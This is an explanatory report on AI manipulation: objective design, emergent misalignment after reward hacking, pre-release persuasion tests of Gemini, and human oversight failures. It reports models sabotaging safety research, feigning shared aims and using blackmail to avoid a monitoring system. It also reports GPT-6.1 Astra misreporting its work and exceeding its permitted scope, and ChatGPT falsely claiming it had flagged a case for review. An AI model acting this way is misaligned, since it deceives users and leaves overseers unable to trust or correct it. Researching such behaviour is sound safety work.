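A path-specific recommender scores content as if the user's taste stayed fixed, but it still shows narrow content twice because that gives the highest available score, 1.2. A myopic recommender does the same because narrow content is more likely to get an immediate click at both steps. The user's taste shifts as much as it would under the ordinary objective, although neither recommender was rewarded for shifting it.

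In the original example, narrow content increased the recommender's reward only because it changed the user, so removing that gain changed the recommender's behaviour. Here the ordinary recommender would show narrow content even if users' tastes never changed, so by Kasirzadeh and Evans' criterion it is not exploiting user tampering. Someone who saw only the recommendations could not tell which of the three objectives had produced them.

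Rewarding a good fit with the user's original taste does not prevent the shift in taste either. If the score is real clicks plus w times the clicks the user would have given with their original taste, narrow content scores 1.5 + 1.2w and varied content scores 1.0 + 1.0w, so narrow content scores higher for any positive w. To prevent the shift, a designer has to penalise it directly, which requires deciding that it is bad for the user.

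Whether narrow content is a problem depends on what it is. Few people would object to jazz. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which the content that best matches a user's present views would also radicalise them. A definition of manipulation that requires intent would probably exclude this case. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition could include it, because it depends on how an output is likely to influence someone, not on why the system produced it.

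Path-specific objectives are safe only if the protected part of a person is stable enough to withstand unintended influence. One counterexample is enough to show that something is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open problem and say that stability will always be a matter of degree.

### When two changes happen together

The recommender example assumed that designers could correctly calculate what the user would have clicked if their taste had not changed. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) argues that a system may get this calculation wrong in a way that brings the manipulation back.

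In one example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players. It can match a beginner with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, blames the loss on the opponent's weapon and buys one. To stop this, the designers make the system predict purchases as if the beginner's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

This works if the choice is between a cheap sword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. A beginner with the original ranking knows that the swords are equal and buys the cheap one, so the system gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

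Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace, which players use differently from a sword. A beginner who loses to a mace ranks maces higher and learns something about how to fight with one. These two changes always happen together, so the system has no data on players who have learned about maces but still rank the weapons as equal, even though it has to predict those players' purchases.

Two explanations fit the system's data equally well. If the system attributes the purchases to the new ranking, it predicts that this player would buy the sword, and the safeguard works. If it attributes them to the new knowledge, it predicts that the player would buy the mace, and it keeps choosing opponents with maces, as it would without the safeguard.

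Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever the protected variable carries much the same information as something else that affects the reward. More data may help, but players who learn about maces without changing their ranking will be rare and possibly strange. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of every player on that artist.

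In a reply below the post, the researchers behind the incentive test agreed that a system can influence a variable it has no incentive to control. They had already changed their term to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish such an incentive from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because a system can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable.

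Another commenter argued more simply that if every post a recommender can choose from changes people's opinions, it will change their opinions whichever post it shows.

A diagram with no path through a person's tastes can therefore support the claim that a system gains nothing by changing them, provided the designers have estimated the effects correctly. But the system might still change people's tastes, so showing that those tastes are safe requires measuring what happens to the people who use it.

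### Manipulation copied from text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. If a character in a novel makes a lover feel guilty for leaving, the model scores better by predicting the character's words accurately. A causal influence diagram of this training contains the text, the prediction and the score, but no reader, so the graphical test finds no incentive to influence anyone. Once developers turn the model into a chatbot, however, it may use similar words on a real user who is trying to log off.

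For this reason, Carroll and colleagues argue that looking only at an objective is often not enough, and that analysts need to consider the whole training setup, including the data, which is the source of the problem here.

Later training with a sound reward may not remove a copied habit. Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy applies to any behaviour. If the reward treats guilt trips and polite goodbyes alike, then by this formula a chatbot that guilt-trips 3% of departing users before the training will still guilt-trip 3% of them afterwards.

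Suppose instead that a polite goodbye earns 1 point more than a guilt trip. The rate then falls to about 1.1% when training pushes gently for reward (β = 1) and about 0.15% when it pushes harder (β = 3). This matters for objectives that work by making a system indifferent, because they remove an incentive to learn manipulation but give a system that already manipulates people no incentive to stop.

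Developers could also try to dilute bad examples with good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to cooking, but it gave some when the questions had a maritime theme. It gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and none to a user who was bored on a road trip.

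Mixing ordinary chat with code that contained security flaws produced the same result. Even when 90% of the examples were flawed code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was prompted to format its answers like code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were flawed. Training a model on up to 10,000 examples of good chat after the flawed code did not fully remove the problem.

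Dubiński and colleagues counted harmful answers of many kinds, including lies and dangerous advice, and did not study manipulation separately. The models also learned from deliberately bad examples in a final round of training, where such examples were more concentrated than they would be in a huge collection of text. But if manipulation follows the same pattern, a chatbot that learned guilt trips mainly from romantic fiction might behave well in most conversations and manipulate users in romantic ones. A developer who claims that a chatbot's objective is safe would therefore also need to know what the model learned before training on that objective.

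### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

A model that learns to exploit a flawed reward in one kind of task may behave worse in others. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) was an early demonstration of this. Language models trained on a series of tasks with flawed rewards, starting with sycophancy, sometimes went on to cheat in more serious ways, including tampering with the reward itself.

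In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave models information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned reward. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming tests. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior emergent misalignment.

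Developers can remove the cause by fixing the tasks so that cheating is not rewarded, but they may not find every flaw. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried ordinary safety training on models that had already learned to cheat, and some misbehaviour remained in certain contexts. The most reliable remedy for models that learned to cheat was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks is acceptable. The model still cheats on them, but this does not lead to other kinds of misbehaviour.

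In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, and gave it hints on how to cheat. They then scored the trained models on ten measures. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, and two came from invented office scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

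Models that learned to cheat scored worse overall than models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes. With inoculation prompting, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn a link between cheating and bad character from their original training text. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They think a model can learn a general strategy of satisfying whoever evaluates it instead of doing the task, and they treat sycophancy as one of its simpler forms. If that were the whole explanation, inoculated models should have become worse too, since they practised the same cheating. The results seem to fit the first explanation better, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour these experiments measured. The second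 could still matter for manipulation, because a person who rates a chatbot's answers is an evaluator.

### A remedy that only looked successful

Prompts protect a model only in training that the developer controls. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to change the model's beliefs in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents, such as news articles, that presented cheating on tests as helping developers find flaws.

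The model seemed to accept this. It spoke well of such cheating, defended its view in debates and approved of its own cheating answers. But after reinforcement learning it behaved worse than models that had not read the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, training runs with the documents finished between 0.37 and 0.55, while runs without them finished between 0.25 and 0.36.

The documents had more predictable effects when they created a new association. In a second experiment, the documents described cheating systems as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. Models that read them and then learned to cheat reasoned this way more. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can add a new association more easily than override an old one, though they tested one model and used far less text than a large developer might. If they are right, a chatbot that seems to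 sincerely disapprove of manipulation might still learn to manipulate people from later training.

Inoculation prompting may also have hidden drawbacks. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with it gave few harmful answers under normal conditions, but gave more when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the two prompts had opposite meanings. The problem was smaller when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is probably closer to how Anthropic trains its models. They did not test reinforcement learning.

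Results on other open models have been less consistent. Some models learned to cheat reliably on programming tasks but showed little or no wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The results seem to depend on the model and may also depend on how it learns about cheating, since models that discover loopholes themselves have not always behaved like those that were told about them.

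### From sabotage to manipulating users

Most of this evidence concerns deception and sabotage. Framing a colleague deceives an employer, and blackmail is coercion. The auditor in Jose and Stastny's experiment scored the model on eight measures, and the closest to user manipulation was whether the model deliberately deceived its user without being asked to. Because the user was another AI model, this score measures how often the model tried to deceive, not whether it could change what a person believed or did.

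Williams and colleagues' simulation is more direct evidence that manipulation itself can spread, because a chatbot trained only to give advice also lied to users about failed bookings. But both tasks rewarded the chatbot for pleasing users, so they are much more alike than programming and conversation are. There is little research on whether cheating on tests makes a chatbot more likely to flatter users or make them feel guilty.

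If learning to cheat in one task can lead a model to manipulate people in another, a developer cannot establish that a chatbot is safe by examining only the objective for its conversations. That objective might not reward influencing users, even though a flawed test in the chatbot's programming tasks taught the model to cheat. A diagram of the programming tasks would not show the danger either, because it would contain no users.

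## How are systems tested for manipulation before release?

Even a system with a sound objective needs to be tested for manipulation. Developers count the manipulative tactics in its messages to measure propensity, or check how much it changes people's beliefs and actions to measure efficacy.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often the company's Gemini 3 Pro model used manipulative tactics and how well it changed people's minds. They found that using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make the model more persuasive.

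### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

The study covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in three countries (the UK, the US and India), with a separate experiment for each combination. The researchers randomly assigned 10,101 online participants to three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate.** Gemini had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
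- **Hidden goal only.** Gemini had the same kind of goal but no instruction to use those tactics. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Cards.** Participants read a set of information cards and did not talk to Gemini. The cards also favoured one side.

Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, either had at least five exchanges with Gemini or read the cards, and then rated their view again. In the policy experiments, one question was whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which worked better but carried more risk of side effects.

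The researchers then gave participants two chances to act on their final view. The first was a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second used some of their bonus payment, for example by donating it to a campaign group or investing it. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

### What the odds ratios show

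The study counts a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side that Gemini or the cards favoured. For participants who started on that side or were neutral, it counts a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

Odds ratios compare Gemini with the cards. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, 327 participants flipped and 175 did not, so the odds of flipping were 327/175, or 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 153/282, or 0.543. The odds ratio is 1.87/0.543, or about 3.44.

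An odds ratio of 1 means that Gemini did no better than the cards. At a ratio of 3.44, the share of people who flipped rose from 35% to 65%, so people were less than twice as likely to flip, not 3.44 times as likely.

The first figure in each cell below is for Gemini when told to manipulate, and the second is for Gemini when given only a hidden goal. A dagger marks ratios too close to 1 to show a clear difference from the cards.

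| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
| Took the free action | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Put money at stake | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

Gemini had the largest effect on beliefs in finance and the smallest in health. In one health comparison, Gemini was given only a hidden goal and strengthened the beliefs of fewer participants than the cards did (50% compared with 58%).

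Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants in the health experiments found Gemini more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful than participants in the other experiments did. The health cards were also more persuasive than the others, perhaps because they presented their content as reviews from a focus group.

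The cards seem to explain much of the gap between subjects. In finance, they strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of participants, so Gemini was compared with a weak baseline. When told to manipulate, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 49% of participants in finance and 59% in health, but the odds ratio was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. Gemini influenced people's health decisions about as much as a set of persuasive reviews did, but a developer who saw only the odds ratios might conclude that it barely influenced them.

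Results also differed by country, with clear differences between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to act on their views, although their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons combine the experimental conditions, so they don't show how much of the difference came from Gemini. They are still a good reason not to assume that a test on Americans will predict what happens in India.

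### Eight tactics and an AI judge

To measure propensity, the researchers looked for eight manipulative cues in Gemini's replies:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger;
- othering and maligning, which means setting one group against another or unfairly blaming it;
- making the person doubt their surroundings, such as the news or people around them;
- making the person doubt their own memory or judgement;
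- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

Another language model judged whether each reply contained any of these cues, but only in the public policy experiments, where the researchers had tested its accuracy. When Gemini was told to use the cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When it had only a hidden goal, 8.8% did. A model with a goal of persuading someone can therefore use manipulative tactics without being told to.

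These percentages are rough because the judge was much better at clear cases than at doubtful ones. It agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with ordinary people on only 57.3% of a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed with the judge more than with ordinary people, but their agreement with the judge was only slightly better than chance. An AI judge has no settled answer to learn when people cannot agree on whether a reply exaggerates a danger.

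The eight cues also leave out some kinds of manipulation, such as misleading a person by calmly presenting true facts that all point one way. Gemini hid its goal in both conditions, and participants did not seem to find it very biased. In the policy experiments with only a hidden goal, they rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective.

### More tactics, similar results

In public policy, where the researchers measured both propensity and efficacy, the outcomes were:

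| Condition | Replies with a cue | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Signed petition | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 56% | 49% | 40% | 15% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 55% | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| Cards | Not measured | 47% | 31% | 34% | 12% |

When told to use cues, Gemini used them more than three times as often, but it changed beliefs and actions only slightly more, by amounts that were not statistically significant. In the other two subjects, telling it to manipulate clearly changed three of the eight outcomes: the strengthening of beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. The instructions can therefore affect beliefs, but the study did not count cues in those subjects.

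Results also varied by cue. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned a group, and less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations, so appeals to fear may put people off, or Gemini may have used them when someone was already resisting.

This is a problem for tests that only count tactics. Suppose a developer retrained a model and its cue rate fell from 30.3% to 8.8%. The test would show a 71% improvement. But if the model then behaved like Gemini with only a hidden goal, the share of people it flipped would fall only from 49% to 46%, so the developer could not conclude from the test that the model had become much less influential.

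The retrained model might still be better, because if it replaced guilt trips with sound arguments, the people it convinced would have been persuaded rationally. Counting tactics is a reasonable way to look for process harm, the harm in how a system influences someone, and a failed guilt trip is still worth preventing. But the counts can't be used to rank models by how much they change people.

Measuring only efficacy has the opposite weakness, because it counts a change of mind the same way whether evidence or a trick caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. Even with both measures, a tester cannot tell which of the 49% changed their minds because of manipulation.

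### Benchmarks and simulated users

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks, standard sets of tests they can run on many models. Some test a model's reply to a single prompt. DarkBench, for instance, tests for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tricks to keep users talking. Other benchmarks simulate a whole conversation.

*CogManip* (2026) is a benchmark of the second kind. It tested 13 models over several turns, with GPT-4o playing the human user and a version of the same model judging the conversation. This makes it easy to compare old and new models under the same conditions. But if GPT-4o misrepresents how people respond to pressure, the error could distort both the conversation and its evaluation.

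A benchmark may also measure only whether a model tries to persuade people. The research organisation FAR.AI uses the APE benchmark to count attempts to persuade people on harmful topics. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, four leading models tested in August 2025 tried to persuade almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on clearly harmful ones. APE is useful for finding models that will help with propaganda, but it does not measure whether their arguments are manipulative or whether anyone would believe them.

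A single score for "manipulativeness" would be misleading, because results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates of manipulation varied widely between prompts and scenarios, and that the models that manipulated most in one task did not necessarily do so in another. The most extreme rates appeared when the prompt explicitly permitted manipulation, which prompts in real products rarely do.

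Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy test with simulated participants, which allows a direct comparison with people:

| Gemini's instructions | Replies with a cue, real participants | Replies with a cue, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The simulation put the first two conditions in the right order but gave rates more than twice as high. The researchers think the rates were higher probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. They had instructed the simulated participants to vary in knowledge and resistance. They could also prompt Gemini to act more adversarially than would have been ethical with real people.

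Simulated users seem better for spotting changes between versions of a model than for predicting how often it will manipulate real users. They cannot show whether real people would change their minds.

The last row comes closest to testing unintended manipulation, because it is the only one in which Gemini had no hidden goal. The 1.9% rate is low, but a chatbot with many users could still produce many manipulative replies at that rate. The rate also comes from conversations about policy, where there was little reason to flatter users or keep them from leaving.

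### AI against expert persuaders

AI systems can now persuade people in text conversations better than human experts can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the persuaders tried to raise people's agreement with positions on UK policy, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more people's views moved than after a chat about something unrelated:

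| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
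| 43 of the same debaters | A further 8 hours of coaching with the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. Everyone except the ordinary group competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the issues.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

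The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive.

At follow-up, typically 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

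The researchers tested persuasion rather than manipulation. They instructed the AI to provide information when discussing policy and measured how much people's views changed, but not whether the AI bypassed their reasoning. Changing someone's view with relevant facts is rational persuasion, even if the AI gives them far more facts than a person could.

But some of the persuasion may have been manipulative. Some models made many false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether people thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relationship with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. A fast stream of claims also leaves people less time to think about each one, which Hackenburg and colleagues suggest may have made the AI's arguments harder to evaluate critically. However, the AI's effects did not fade faster than those of the human persuaders.

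Such results are best read as a warning about what a model could do if it had a bad objective or a malicious user. They do not show that it manipulates people in ordinary use.

### What short experiments leave out

The human experiments involved small stakes. Participants in the Gemini study risked a few dollars at most, and their main investment decision was imaginary. Someone deciding where to put their savings might be more careful, or might be more vulnerable because they are frightened. Researchers cannot ethically seriously harm participants to find out.

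The conversations were also short, typically lasting 14 minutes in the policy experiments run by Hackenburg and colleagues. A tester would not see a chatbot win someone's trust over several months and then take advantage of it, or make them dependent on its company. Repeated conversations might maintain effects that fade after one, or they might teach people to be sceptical.

Neither study tested companionship or mental health conversations, although De Freitas and colleagues had already found guilt trips in companion apps. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with ordinary users.

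### Deciding whether to release

Google DeepMind introduced a formal threshold for manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale.

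The company tests new models before their first external release. It sets an "alert threshold" below the full threshold as an early warning. If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the full threshold and plan a response. If it reaches the full threshold, they must add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can release the model externally only after an internal body accepts the safety case.

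The definition does not quantify "substantially", so an odds ratio of 3.44 for an imaginary investment does not by itself show whether a model has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change considerably. When judging the remaining risk, the company may also consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. This could weaken the threshold in practice, because the models that outperformed experts in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments came from four different companies.

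The threshold also covers only deliberate misuse that could cause severe harm. A chatbot that flatters users because training rewarded flattery might never reach it. Preventing that kind of manipulation depends on testing whether a model tends to manipulate users and on the developer's willingness to act on the results, which OpenAI promised to do after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

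In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, having planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and that it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

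Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse at balancing the two.

These reports concern deception and exceeding authorised scope. They are not evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra flattered users, pressured them or changed their opinions. The model's misreporting of its work is still relevant, because a person who believes a false report cannot properly judge or correct what the model did. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of how a model tends to behave, even when the model is more capable than before. But the accounts largely rely on one report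 in the *Wall Street Journal* and describe the test results only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell what standard OpenAI set or how far the model fell short of it.

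## How well can people monitor a system in use?

People can monitor an AI system in use only if they see the relevant behaviour, understand it, have time to act and have the authority to intervene. Cases where one of these conditions fails are easy to find. In 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user called Allan Brooks in a delusion for weeks. OpenAI had built software that could recognise the problem, but apparently the results never reached anyone who could have acted on them.

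Monitoring has to catch what tests before release leave out, such as a conversation that runs for a month with one vulnerable person.

### Conditions for effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so hiring reviewers is not enough by itself.

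In the framework, overseers gather information, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and watch what the intervention changes, then repeat the process. The table groups the framework's preconditions for this process under four headings and adds an invented example of failure for each.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the behaviour | The right information reaches overseers promptly, and they notice it | A reviewer sees one friendly message and not the month of messages before it |
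| Understanding it | Overseers judge correctly how likely and how serious the harm is | A reviewer takes flattery for good customer service |
| Time to act | A practical intervention exists before the harm occurs | The user has already spent their savings |
| Authority to intervene | Overseers have the permission, skill and willingness to act | A reviewer can close an account but cannot change the model |

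The harm gets through if any one of the four conditions fails. If each condition held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in 41%.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, which adds two conditions about the overseers themselves. Overseers need to be in control of what they are doing, which rules out exhaustion, and they need to want to do the job properly. A reviewer paid by the number of cases closed may not meet the second condition, even with perfect information.

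Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight stops or corrects a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and leads to changes such as retraining. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Nobody can read every reply of a popular chatbot before the user does, so software has to handle most real-time oversight, and people contribute mainly at the other two layers. This arrangement suits detecting manipulation fairly well, because a pattern of flattery may be obvious across thousands of conversations even if no single reply reveals it.

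Having several layers of oversight creates a risk that no one takes responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that two official overseers could each assume the other was responsible.

### From a flag to a change in the model

For a deployed chatbot, the chain of review has three links:

1. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, scan conversations and flag suspicious ones.
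2. People read the flagged conversations, and ideally a sample of the others.
3. Someone with authority restricts an account, changes the model or withdraws it.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes similar first steps. The company's automated systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. The company assesses the accounts or conversations that these systems flag and can revoke a user's access. It checks some material in real time. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that classifiers check text, images and audio as they arrive and that people help review harmful material, with child sexual abuse material as the main example.

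Both descriptions mostly concern users who break the rules. When a chatbot is manipulative, its own messages are the problem and the user is at risk. Closing the user's account might protect that person, but the model would keep manipulating everyone else. A company therefore needs classifiers that check the chatbot's messages, and must send the results to people who can change the model.

Such classifiers seem feasible. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a language model as a monitor for signs that a user was forming a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot. The monitor evaluated the user's messages and the chatbot's replies separately, using the whole earlier conversation as context, and repeated each evaluation several times independently. This was only a feasibility study, and running a large model several times on every message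 would be expensive for a product with millions of users.

The number of false alarms also matters. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is manipulative, and that a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 900 manipulative ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flags would be correct. If each flagged conversation took five minutes to review, reviewers would need more than 900 hours. A stricter classifier that caught 60% of the manipulative conversations and flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would cut the review time to about 130 hours, and 38% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 400 manipulative conversations instead of 100.

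These numbers are invented, but monitoring for any rare behaviour involves the same trade-off. Reviewers who find that eleven out of twelve flags are false may also start to dismiss the correct ones.

### Allan Brooks and the unused classifiers

Brooks is a Canadian small-business owner who had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He stopped believing this after around three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

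Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then analysed the logs with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he writes that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that these tools marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming how unique the user was.

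Adler produced these flags himself, after the event. OpenAI had developed the classifiers with MIT and released them publicly earlier that year, but Landymore found no statement that the company was using them on live conversations. So reviewers do not seem to have ignored a warning. Adler told Nolan that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The percentages would also be more informative alongside a figure for ordinary conversations, since a classifier that often flags harmless encouragement would be hard to act on. Still, a reviewer would probably want to see a month of almost constant agreement with one user about saving the world.

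Human review did no better. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later said it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the case for human review. These claims were false. ChatGPT had no way to start a review or to check whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. A user who believed the claims might have stopped trying to reach a person.

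Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm, offering full transcripts and asking for the case to go to the trust and safety or legal team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. The next was a general message about chatbots making mistakes, which suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time with more detail and files of excerpts, and again got no response that addressed his report.

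The case met almost none of the four conditions. Apparently nobody received the classifier results. Support staff received a clear account only after the harm had happened, and they either did not recognise how serious it was or could not pass it on. Adler has some sympathy for the company, which gets a huge number of questions and has many support staff who are not equipped to deal with a user in crisis.

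OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the model's responses to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions. These claims are hard for outsiders to check. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Withdrawing a model also has limits. OpenAI had begun rolling back the sycophantic GPT-4o update in late April, but Brooks's delusion developed in May.

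Monitoring can also fail when people don't act properly on a warning, as one lawsuit alleges. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes the complaint in *Doe v. OpenAI*, brought by a woman whose former partner stalked her. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT deepened the man's delusions. It also alleges that an automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity related to weapons, and that a member of the safety team restored it the next day, treating the deactivation as a mistake. When the woman reported him in November, OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. These are the plaintiff's claims, not a court's findings.

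If the account is accurate, the classifier worked and the reviewer had the authority to act, but the reviewer misinterpreted the case. The flag's category may have contributed, because a reviewer checking whether a user is really planning an attack may not consider whether the chatbot is making that user's delusions worse.

### Why overseers miss things

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it and several related problems. People who see a system's answer before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it. People who have to approve one action after another get tired and stop paying attention to what they approve. Software developers who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) tend to assume that an agent will follow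 its plan and that code is correct if it passes the tests.

A reviewer of chatbot conversations could fall into the same habits. If they see that a classifier rated a conversation 95% likely to be harmless, they may read it less carefully than if they had to judge it before seeing the rating. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poor at watching passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting a system's output quickly.

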